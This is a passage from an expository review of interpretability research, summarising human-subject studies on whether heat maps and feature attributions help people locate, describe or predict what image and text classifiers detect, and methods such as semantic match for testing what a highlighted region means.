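Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, with heat maps showing where it was active in each. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. Others wrote a short description of it. The researchers scored each description's plausibility by using CLIP to compare it with the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. They scored its agreement by comparing it with other people's descriptions of the same feature. They analysed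 about 13,400 answers from the 377 people who passed their checks.

| Model | Location (chance = 50) | Plausibility (chance = 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

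People did better than chance with every model, so they could make some sense of the features. But all four foundation models scored lower on location, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, which is about the same size. People were most confident with DINOv2, even though it had the lowest scores for location and agreement, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is evidently poor evidence that they do.

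More capable models were not easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between their measures of interpretability and performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping the parts of an object. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent, which may be too strong for a sample of six models. Plausibility had a correlation of −0.77 (p = 0.072) with performance at dividing images into regions, so a trade-off remains possible.

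Features were easier to understand if they were active in small, well-defined areas. The rank correlations between this property and the three measures ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. Models were also easier to understand if they grouped things into broad categories as people do, although this result was significant on only one of two datasets. But models that used the same parts of an image as people did were not significantly easier to understand. A heat map that highlights the region a person would have chosen is therefore weak evidence that the model detected the same thing there.

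### Comparing categories and labels

Another approach is to compare how models and people organise concepts. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, start from a human hierarchy, in which oak and maple belong under "tree", for example. They take the probabilities that a model gives to the specific classes and add them up to get the probability of each broader category. They then measure how much uncertainty disappears at the higher level, using entropy:

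H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a model splits its probability 60/20/20 between three classes, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. If all three are species of tree, the category "tree" gets 100%, so the entropy over categories is zero. If the three classes belong to three different categories, such as large animals and vegetables, the entropy over categories is still 1.37 bits. The output has the same entropy over classes in both cases, but only the confusion between trees follows the human hierarchy. Two other measures show which pairs of concepts a model confuses and whether it prefers specific or general answers.

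Boggust and colleagues applied this method to a small image classifier with 100 classes. Grouping babies, boys, girls, men and women under "people" removed 74% of the model's uncertainty about pictures of them. But half of the model's mistakes involved at least four unrelated concepts, so those mistakes were not near misses. Sometimes the problem was the hierarchy, which put sharks under fish and whales under aquatic mammals even though the two are hard to tell apart in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it can show that a model confuses oaks with maples but not which internal feature makes them similar.

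Labels for individual neurons depend on human choices too. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a neuron with a short formula such as "(cat and white) or dog". Across a set of images, an algorithm finds the regions that fit each formula and chooses the formula whose regions best overlap those where the neuron is active. This requires a map of where each concept appears, which can come from human annotators or from another model that outlines objects by name.

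The two sources often led to different labels when neurons were most active. In a network that recognises types of places, they shared 91% of the labels in one of the lower ranges of activity but only 56% in the highest. Some disagreements were over wording, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others arose because the list of concepts had no suitable entry, as with a neuron that seemed to respond to shop windows, for which both methods gave related terms instead. Disagreement over a label therefore doesn't prove that the neuron has detected something strange. In the highest range, even the best formulas overlapped the neurons' activity by only 7% to 8% of the combined area on average, so agreement doesn't prove much either.

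### Concepts that conflict because one is missing

A missing concept can also make the known ones appear to contradict each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine someone who believes that the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, which the person can't explain without the concept of depth.

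The formal definition uses two known concepts and one feature that the researchers extract from a model without labels. Let Z be the similarity between the two concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to the feature. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ · S₂)

In the example, Z is negative because the two distances normally oppose each other. Greater depth shortens both, so S₁ and S₂ are also negative and their product is positive. The product and Z have different signs, which suggests that a concept is missing. Parisini and colleagues calculate the similarities using only the directions in the model's activity that affect the prediction, with a focus on borderline cases. Ordinary geometric similarity did not detect the conflict in their experiments.

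In one experiment, researchers used 28,000 news headlines labelled for sarcasm to train models that first estimate named concepts and then decide using only those concepts. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but emotional intensity goes with both. The researchers' measure, frustration, was higher between positive and negative sentiment in models without intensity than in models with it. A test on photographs of gulls and terns gave a similar result. The evidence is thin, since the p-value was 0.0488 and the researchers had picked the missing concepts in advance. The measure can indicate that a vocabulary is incomplete, but someone still has to work out which concept is missing.

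### Evidence that models and people converge

Models' features seem to be becoming more like people's in some ways. CLIP came close to human results in Burgert and colleagues' tests, which suggests that learning from captions encourages more human-like features. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of image models makes them rely less on texture and more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a ResNet-50 whose training imitated the development of human vision. Its preference for shape was nearly human and much stronger than that of the other models in the comparison, including vision-language models.

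*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined recent models with probes, simple programs that try to read a property from a network's internal activity. In most of the models, probes could use shape to separate an object from its background, and in several of them random textures made no difference. This shows that the networks contain the information, but not that they use it to produce their answers. There is also still no direct comparison with people.

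Tests that damage an image show what information a model needs, but not what features it builds from that information. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, CLIP was closer to people than an ordinary vision transformer was. But in Colin and colleagues' study, people found CLIP's features harder to locate than ViT-B's, with scores of 79.7 for CLIP and 86 for ViT-B.

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that similar internal representations do not guarantee that a model uses concepts as people do. They mention a classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. They also describe a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The pointing is consistent with the word meaning "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". Similarly,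 a heat map that highlights the rabbit does not show which of these concepts the model is using.

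## Do attributions help people predict what a model will do?

An attribution leaves gaps that its reader has to fill. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) describe these gaps using psychological research on how people explain behaviour. They imagine a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. The car was doing 50 km/h where the limit was 20, because dirt on its camera had made it misread a sign. It then hit a bump that it couldn't detect and left the road. A full explanation of the crash has four parts:

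- what the car represented, namely a speed limit of 50
- the causes of that representation, which were the sign, the camera and the dirt
- other causes, such as the bump, which affected the outcome without changing what the car represented
- a contrast case, such as the same drive with a clean camera

An attribution shows which parts of the input were causes, but not how the model represented them. For text, it usually omits the contrast case too. Suppose a model labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". Jacovi and colleagues point out that the model may have represented the word as a nationality, making the relevant comparison "Best Indian I've ever had!", or as a kind of food, making it "Best fish I've ever had!"

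These two readings can lead to different predictions. Under either one, a reader will expect the Indian review to score well. But a reader who thinks the model scores reviews higher for mentioning any nationality will expect the fish review to score worse, while one who thinks it does so for any kind of food will expect the fish review to score well too. At least one of them will be wrong about the fish review, even though both saw the same correct highlight.

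People tend to fill such gaps by imagining what they would have thought in the model's place. Jacovi and colleagues call this anthropomorphic bias and cite evidence that both computer science students and laypeople have it. They consider an explanation successful if the reader's idea of the model does not conflict with the model's later behaviour. They recommend letting readers try out changed inputs so that they can discover their wrong guesses. Their analysis is theoretical, so it identifies where readers could go wrong but not how often they do.

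### Matching heat maps and confirmation bias

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates how little a heat map can convey with a photograph of a husky and two heat maps. One map shows the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", but they look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first map would probably conclude that the network had recognised the dog's face. The second map undermines that conclusion, because the same region also counts as evidence for a flute.

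Heat maps tend to highlight edges, so the maps for several labels can look alike even if the network is always wrong. These maps may still be faithful, since a network can compute different internal features from the same pixels. Rudin objects to the common practice of showing maps only for the correct label, which gives readers false confidence in both the explanation and the model.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes, makes readers easy to mislead in this way. A person who knows that a picture shows a dog sees the head highlighted, thinks of ears and a snout, and takes the map as confirmation that the network detected them too. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant who was reading the expression on a face while a mask left only the important regions visible: "I should be correct since I see the curvy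 mouth highlighted by the AI."

Asking people whether they like an explanation won't reveal this bias. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heat maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. A better test is simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how accurately the recipient of a model's explanations can predict its outputs.

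### Learning to predict an image classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment of this kind with 1,150 people. In the main experiment, each participant completed three rounds of studying five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicting its outputs for seven new images. Six groups also saw heat maps while studying the images, with a different attribution method for each group. Another group saw no explanations, and a control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without using the classifier. Nobody saw maps for the new images, so the maps could not give away the answers.

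For each method, the researchers calculated

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

and combined the results of the three rounds. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. There were three tasks:

- In "husky or wolf", the researchers had trained the network on biased photographs, so it relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass.
- In "leaves", the network separated two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape, so participants needed finer details such as veins and leaf margins.
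- In "kit fox or red fox", a standard network had misclassified half of the photographs.

| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
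| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, and Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network.

The maps were most useful for huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the outputs, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. The gains on leaves were smaller. SmoothGrad raised accuracy in the last round from 78.6% to 86.3%, and plain gradients and integrated gradients were the only other methods with a significant effect. None of the methods helped with the foxes. In the last round, people without explanations scored 58.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and those with Grad-CAM scored 54.1%.

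The best method also depended on the task. Grad-CAM worked best for huskies and wolves but did not help significantly with leaves, while plain gradients worked best for leaves but did not help significantly with huskies and wolves. Perhaps Grad-CAM's coarse map is good enough to separate an animal from its background but not to show the fine details of a leaf.

### Judging whether a model is right

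People often want to know whether to accept a model's answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 laypeople an image with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. Others saw a map that highlighted the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group also saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

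| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday categories (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heat maps made little difference for everyday categories, and the three kinds did not differ significantly. For dog breeds, both extremal perturbation and similar images made people significantly less accurate. The test was deliberately hard, since a third of the images in the pool had correct labels, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial examples. Rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored on dogs.

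When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results to match the usual share of errors, the maps looked better on ordinary photographs of everyday categories. The classifier alone, using a fixed confidence threshold to accept or reject its own labels, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and its confidence reached 84.8%, and people with heat maps reached up to 88.8%. But the map made without using the classifier also helped, so at least some of the benefit may come from directing people's attention to the object rather than from giving them information about the model.

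Explanations can also lead people to trust a classifier too much. People who saw explanations tended to accept its labels more often, except those shown the map of the prominent object, who tended to reject more. On adversarial pictures of dogs, adding an explanation tended to make people agree with wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues note that the heat maps often covered a broad part of the dog's body without picking out any particular feature. In a small test of machine-learning researchers, five scored 68.0% with Grad-CAM and six who saw similar images instead scored 76.7%, which gives no sign that expertise solves the problem.

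Attributions ought to be easier to understand for tables than for photographs, because the reader already knows what "number of bedrooms" means. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to compare pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. Participants saw bar charts of each feature's importance and had to choose which model would be more accurate. The researchers tested both models on New York listings, where the New York model did better. Some participants unknowingly saw a placebo, a bar chart of random numbers.

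With SHAP, people chose the right model 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the placebo. The weights of two simple linear models, which many researchers regard as easy to interpret, gave 54.2% and 50.9%, no better than the placebo's random bars. The results also depended heavily on the data. With 19 numerical features, people were right 52.6% of the time with SHAP and 49.5% with the placebo. With eight more features, most of them categorical, accuracy rose to 69.5% with SHAP, but also to 60.2% with the placebo.

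Random bars contain no information about which model is better, so people must have reached 60.2% some other way. The display also showed each model's error on the listing, and Dinu and colleagues suggest that people may have followed this clue despite instructions not to rely on it. The model with the smaller error was the right choice in six out of ten cases in the larger dataset and five out of ten in the smaller one. Without the placebo, SHAP would have seemed to add almost 20 points to random guessing on the larger dataset, but it added only about 9 points compared with the random bars.

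Familiar feature names are therefore not enough to make attributions useful. However, to choose well, participants needed to understand the models and also have some idea of what really determines prices in New York.

### Recognising a region that a method has selected

Another way to study heat maps is to show people only the highlighted regions. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) blacked out all but the most important 5% of each picture and asked participants whether the remaining fragments matched a word such as "lighthouse". Some fragments came from explanations of a network's decisions, produced by Grad-CAM or by XRAI, which combines integrated gradients with image regions. Others came from people in an earlier study, who had either drawn around the important parts of each picture or looked at them while a camera tracked their eyes.

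In the harder of two experiments, wrong words always came from the same type of picture, so that a lighthouse might follow the word "windmill". The 24 participants made the following errors:

| Source of the fragments | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| People's drawings | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
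| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

Fragments chosen by people were easier to recognise overall, but Grad-CAM's were just as recognisable for indoor scenes. Grad-CAM often selected the dishes on a dining table, whereas XRAI selected table legs, or computer screens that looked like plain dark squares. Both methods were explaining the same decisions by the same network, so whether a network's evidence looks sensible or strange to people can depend largely on the attribution method.

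Müller and colleagues also tested the network on the fragments. For objects, the right label was among its top five predictions for 80% of the fragments from drawings, 50% of those from XRAI and 30% of those from Grad-CAM. The network failed on every fragment of an indoor scene, while people had an error rate of only 6% on the indoor fragments from Grad-CAM. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the network had to choose from 365 labels and the black masks were unlike its training images. Still, a person can recognize a dining room from a region that doesn't contain enough information for the network to classify it correctly.

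This experiment cannot show whether heat maps are useful. As Müller and colleagues acknowledge, they had no comparison without explanations, and a person who could see the whole picture would obviously have done better than one who saw 5% of it.

### Do newer studies change the picture?

*SketchXplain* replaces heat maps with line drawings that emphasise features such as wrinkles and the shape of the mouth. Zhang and colleagues showed 176 people faces, heat maps or drawings for as little as a thirtieth of a second, then asked which of six expressions they had seen. People's answers matched the AI's label least often when they saw heat maps without the photograph, and longer viewing did not help. Their answers matched more often when parts of the photograph were visible under the heat map, or when they saw the line drawings.

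This supports the idea that people need to see shapes as well as locations. But participants only had to recognise the expression that each picture conveyed, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, this did not test whether they could predict the AI. The heat maps were also at an unusual disadvantage because they were shown without their photographs. The sketches were made by extra steps outside the original classifier, which trace lines in the photograph and adjust them to match the predicted label. A sketch could therefore show a convincing smile that played no part in the classifier's decision.

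A map can also mislead by adding a feature that isn't in the original image. In a smaller set of interviews about skin lesions, one participant mistook uneven grey shading from the mask for variation in the lesion's colour, which is a warning sign of melanoma.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) turned attributions for three language models into sentences. A judge had to predict how each model would answer a second question about the same passage. Telling it which sentence had mattered most for the first answer increased its exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points. Telling it which single token had mattered most made little difference, with changes from −1.1 to +0.6 points. Rewriting the attributions in more fluent English increased exact matches by only about 2 points. The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped most, increasing exact matches by 18 to 24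 points.

The result fits Jacovi and colleagues' account, because a sentence preserves some of the context that a single word lacks. But the judge was a language model, GPT-5-mini, rather than a person, and such simulators can bypass explanations (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*). Some of the gains also came from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2.

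People identify what a map or concept refers to in other recent experiments. In *ConEx* (2026), for example, 58 people matched highlighted concepts to candidates. None of these studies repeats the test of huskies, leaves and foxes with current models, so the 2021 experiment remains the most direct evidence on whether heat maps help people predict what an image classifier will do.

### Where, but not what

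Colin and colleagues considered three reasons why the maps might have failed with foxes. The first was that the maps were unfaithful to the classifier. The researchers tested this by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell, but they found no pattern that could explain the failure. If anything, the more faithful methods were slightly less useful. The second was that the maps were too complex. Simpler maps, measured by how small their files were when compressed, helped more with huskies and wolves, but complexity could not explain the result for foxes either.

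Their preferred explanation is that a map shows which part of an image a model uses, but not what the model detects there. A map that highlights a fox's ears, for example, doesn't show whether the model responds to their width or to how pointed they are. The researchers used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes in each task. The more alike these regions looked, the less the maps helped, and the regions for foxes were very similar with every method.

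This is plausible, but the correlation comes from only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and subject matter. Similar regions make a task harder even without a map, and the people who saw no explanations also did badly on foxes. A more decisive experiment would be to tell some participants what the model had detected, for example "narrow, pointed ears", and check whether their predictions improved.

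The design rules out some alternative explanations. Overtrust can't explain the result, because participants had to predict the classifier's output without seeing its answer or a map. The classifier's mistakes don't fully explain it either, since it also misclassified half of the huskies and wolves. The control maps make it unlikely that participants improved on the other tasks merely because they had something extra to look at. Unfaithful maps are harder to rule out entirely, because deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Overtrust and difficulty both remain possible causes in Nguyen and colleagues' study of dog breeds.

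Fel, who worked on the fox experiment, suggests in his thesis that models may need to become more like people, or that explanations may need to contain more information. The experiment doesn't show which. Readers could often guess the right feature from its location if the network used the same features they do, and they wouldn't have to guess if the explanation named the feature.

Maps seem to work well when people can answer the question from location alone. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people used heat maps to identify which of at least two objects in a picture the model was focusing on. On an attention-check picture, where the map closely matched the object, 98% answered correctly. This picture was meant to be easy, but when a map separates a dog from a bicycle, the reader needs little more to answer.

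In the leaf task, the maps improved people's predictions even though highlighting a vein doesn't show what to look for in it. Perhaps the maps showed people where to compare the leaves, and they could then see the difference themselves. All three results fit the rule that a map helps if people can spot the relevant difference once they know where to look. This rule needs testing on new tasks because it comes from these same results.

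Even with huskies and wolves, people had to work out part of the explanation themselves. The maps highlighted the background, and participants could easily think of snow. But someone who thought the network detected any bright background would have made much the same predictions, at least until they saw a photograph of a husky on white sand. So a person can predict a model well on familiar photographs and still be wrong about what it detects.

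## How can a reader test what a highlighted region means?

A reader who sees a highlighted region can only guess what the model detected there, but other inputs offer a way to check the guess. Cinà and colleagues imagine a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. The heat maps highlight build-ups of fat in the liver, and the clinician, who knows fatty liver well, assumes that the model does too. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, treat such a reading as a hypothesis. There is a semantic match if what the explanation captures agrees with what its reader takes it to mean. To find out, they ask two questions:

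- Does every case with a similar explanation satisfy the hypothesis?
- Does every case that satisfies the hypothesis produce a similar explanation?

If a model labels a picture "dog" and the reader thinks the heat map highlights the tail, the reader can test this in two ways. The first is to collect pictures with similar maps and check whether those maps also highlight tails. The second is to collect pictures of animals with tails and check whether their maps resemble the original map. This second set can include animals other than dogs, such as panthers, because a model can use the same feature for several labels.

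This test is much better than looking at one map, but a clear yes to both questions would only show that the reader is right about the location. A model that responds to the tail's outline and a model that responds to its fur could both pass.

### Rules about scores

To run the test, someone has to define "similar" and "satisfies the hypothesis" precisely. Zhou and colleagues had already done something like this for words with EXSUM, the framework behind the failed rules about "memorable" and filler words. An EXSUM rule has a condition that picks out certain words and a range in which their scores should fall. Three measures describe how good a rule is:

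- Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range.
- Sharpness is one minus the chance that a randomly chosen word's score would fall in that range.

The rule based on "memorable" covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but its validity is very low. Widening the predicted range makes the rule mostly valid but lowers its sharpness to 28.6%, so a random word would meet the prediction 71% of the time.

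Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules that together covered every word. On new sentences, the rules were right for 89.4% of words, but random scores would have been right for about 74%. The work did unexpectedly show that filler words tended to have positive scores. This happened because SHAP measures a word's effect by hiding it, and the model rated the ungrammatical sentence that was left as more negative.

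### Coherence and discrimination

Cinà and colleagues extend these rules from single words to high-level features. Their hypotheses have the form "if A, then the explanation shows B". For a model that judges whether a road is safe, A could be "the image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing", and B could be "at least 80% of the total score falls inside the box around the crossing".

Validity can mislead because it counts a near miss as a complete failure. Suppose that ten images satisfy A, and that two models both give the crossing 85% of the score in four of them. In the other six, the crossing gets 75% with the first model and 5% with the second. Validity is 40% for both models, even though the first meets or nearly meets the rule every time and the second gives the crossing little of the score in most images.

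Cinà and colleagues therefore also measure how far apart the explanations are. Let sᵢ be the share of the score inside the box in image i, and let c be a reference image that satisfies the hypothesis. The distance is

d(i, c) = |sᵢ − s_c|

and the median of these distances measures coherence. With a reference at 85%, the median distance is 0.10 for the first model and 0.80 for the second. However, a median takes no account of how far away the more distant half of the cases are. If six images had reached 85% and only four had fallen short, the median distance would have been zero for both models.

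The other measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen case that follows the rule lies closer to the reference than a randomly chosen case that breaks it. An AUC of 1 means the distance separates the two kinds of case perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

The AUC can be high partly because the rule and the distance both depend on the same number, sᵢ. If the reference has the largest share, every case above the threshold is closer to it than every case below, so the AUC is 1 whatever the model does. Random shares with no connection to any model also give a high AUC. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rule requires at least 50%, the AUC averaged over every reference that satisfies the rule is 11/12, or about 0.92.

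The median distance would reveal this, since it lies between 0.25 and 0.5 for those random shares. But an AUC means little without a comparison, such as the AUC for randomly generated maps. Dinu and colleagues used random bar charts in their Airbnb experiment for the same reason.

### A table with a known answer

Cinà and colleagues first tried their procedure on an artificial table with three inputs. Two of them, x₁ and x₂, can be any number, and x₃ is 0 or 1. The label depends on whether

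x₁x₃ − (1 − x₃)x₁ + x₂

is positive. A higher x₁ therefore raises the total when x₃ is 1 and lowers it when x₃ is 0. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned to predict the labels almost perfectly. The hypothesis was that x₁ gets a positive SHAP score whenever x₁ is negative and x₃ is 0, as the formula suggests it should.

Here the researchers measured the straight-line distance between two sets of SHAP scores. The AUC was 0.99 and the median distance was 0.20. Some cases were far from the reference only because their scores for x₂ differed, although the hypothesis does not involve x₂. When the researchers left x₂ out of the distance, the median fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92, and they concluded that the match was reasonable.

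The conclusion is probably right because the formula is known, but the lower median is weak evidence for it. Leaving out an input can never lengthen a straight-line distance, so the median could not have risen. There is also no fixed standard for how small a median distance should be.

### Big and small shapes

A more difficult case is the network that judges whether the red shape in an image is big or small. The images come from Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, who define a shape as big if its area is above

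T = Max − k(Max − Min)

where Max and Min are the areas of the biggest and smallest shapes in the image. The value of k varies a little around 0.29, which fits how people use such words. Take a red square with an area of 90 in an image whose smallest shape has an area of 30. If the biggest shape has an area of 100, the threshold is 79.7 and the square is big. If the biggest has an area of 120, the threshold is 93.9 and the same square is small.

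Cinà and colleagues trained a network that got 91.5% of these judgements right. They then tested hypotheses such as "at least 10% of the score falls on the red shape" and "less than 5% falls on the red shape". The high AUCs and median distances of typically around 0.06 together imply that the red shape never got much of the score. Even the red, biggest and smallest shapes together tended to get less than half. Since only these three determine the label, the researchers take this as proof that the network relies on spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany the right answer in the data but do not determine it.

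SHAP can give credit to smaller shapes even when a network correctly finds the biggest one, because the network has to compare them. For example, consider a model that outputs the larger of two areas, 120 and 110, with a baseline of zero. The larger shape raises the output by 120 if it is included first and by 10 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 65. The smaller shape raises the output by 110 or by nothing, so its value is 55. It gets nearly half the credit, although the output is the larger area.

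Noise could also lower the boxes' share. For example, an image of 10,000 pixels might have 300 pixels inside the boxes that score 1 each. The other 9,700 score +0.1 or −0.1 at random, so their effects roughly cancel out. But Cinà and colleagues add up the absolute values of the scores. The background then adds up to 970 and the boxes to 300, so the boxes get 24% of the total.

The network's accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut. Pezzelle and Fernández suspected that their own models might call a shape big only if it was the biggest, so they made a test set in which the question was never about the biggest or smallest shape. Two models still scored about 87%, compared with about 94% on the ordinary test. The new set also had more borderline cases, which explains at least part of the drop.

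In a harder task, the models had to compare a shape only with others of the same kind, such as a rectangle with the other rectangles. When the researchers removed the biggest and smallest of that kind from the questions, one model's accuracy fell from 78% to 48%, slightly below chance, so it must have been relying on a shortcut. These models also read a sentence about the image, so the results aren't direct evidence about Cinà and colleagues' network, but the same kind of test would work on it.

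A more direct test would be to enlarge the biggest shape from 100 to 120 and leave the red square at 90. A network that compares sizes correctly should then change its answer from "big" to "small", while one that uses only the red square's area should keep the same answer.

### Vehicles and first sentences

Cinà and colleagues also trained a network to detect whether a photograph contains a vehicle, which it did with 87.6% accuracy. The median distance was about 0.45 when the hypothesis required at least 90% of the score to fall on the target object, and about the same when it required less than 10%. A typical object therefore got roughly half of the score, and the researchers conclude that the network focuses substantially on the objects, as it should. But if a bus fills half a photograph, scores scattered at random would also put about half of their total on the bus. A reader therefore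 needs to compare the object's share of the score with the share of the photograph that its box covers.

Their experiment with text is more convincing because they created the bias themselves. They trained two copies of BERT, an early language model, to find answers to questions in short passages. One copy was trained only on passages with the answer in the first sentence, and the other on passages where the answer could appear anywhere. The researchers measured how much of the SHAP score went to the first sentence.

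For the biased model, the first sentence typically got at least half of the score, wherever the answer was. For the unbiased model, it most often got between 10% and 20%. When the answer really was in the first sentence and the models found it, both gave that sentence a large share. This suggests that the unbiased model used the first sentence when the answer was there.

The AUC was less helpful. The biased model's AUC dropped for the hypothesis that the first sentence gets at least half of the score, because many of its cases lay just above or below that threshold. A low AUC can therefore mean that the threshold falls in the middle of the data, even when the reader has the right idea about the model.

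A simple histogram of the shares also distinguished the two models, as did their accuracy, because the biased model did well when the answer was in the first sentence and poorly on the standard test. The experiment shows that SHAP scores can reflect a known bias, but not that the procedure can find a bias that simpler checks would miss. *Fishing for biases* (Deponte, 2024), a thesis on the same kind of experiment, compares the median distance and the AUC with alternative measures.

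Two models, one biased and one unbiased, are also too few to estimate the sensitivity and specificity that Bilodeau and colleagues use to judge conclusions drawn from attributions.

### When the scores are skewed

These tests all depend on reasonably faithful attributions, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge. The hypotheses are about attribution scores, so a method that always scored the first sentence highest would seem to confirm a first-sentence bias in any model.

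Attribution methods can favour certain token positions even when the data contain no pattern to learn. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so the highest-scoring token should have been equally likely to appear at any position. With plain gradients, it appeared much more often at certain positions, such as the first token in one of the tests. A version of SHAP was also uneven, though usually less so. Two standard measures of faithfulness did not identify the most skewed method.

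On real sentences about causes and effects, BERT's scores leaned slightly towards the last sentence. That is the opposite of the bias in the question-answering experiment, which also used the same attribution method on both models, so a skew of this kind is unlikely to explain the difference between the models. It would be a more serious problem for someone who had only one model to test.

A successful test also applies only to the model it was run on. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made equivalent predictions. On the same training data, attributions were perfectly correlated between models of the same type but often differed between types, such as decision trees and linear models. If a decision tree replaces an equally accurate linear model, the reader has to test again what the explanations mean.

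### Changing the input

The procedure can only test hypotheses that someone has written down. In the shape experiment, it indicated that most of the score fell outside three particular shapes, but it did not identify what the network was using instead. Cinà and colleagues hope to automate the search for hypotheses. Even then, testing each one would require a way to locate the feature, such as a box around a tail, and people are unlikely to have marked a pattern they have no name for.

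An intervention means changing the input and running the model again, so it doesn't depend on attributions. To find out whether a classifier uses the shape of a dog's tail or its fur, a researcher could straighten the tail in one copy of the picture and change the fur in another. If only the change of fur lowers the score for "dog", the fur is the better explanation, which no rule about boxes could show. For the question-answering models, the researcher could move the first sentence to the end of the passage. If the facts stay the same but the answer changes, the model probably depends on position.

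Pezzelle and Fernández tested models in this way after training them on sentences that used "big" only for circles and rectangles and "small" only for squares and triangles. Their best model was right 85% of the time on these combinations, but only 15% of the time when they swapped the adjectives, so that the sentences described small circles and big squares. The model had learned a separate rule for each kind of shape and was ignoring the words "big" and "small", which a map highlighting the right shapes could easily have hidden.

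Interventions can mislead too. Erasing a tail may leave a smear unlike anything in the training data, and the smear itself may change the model's output. Making several different edits helps, including some to parts of the picture that shouldn't matter. The researcher still has to think of the right edits, though a heat map can suggest where to make them.

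## How can an explanation be restated in familiar inputs and outputs?

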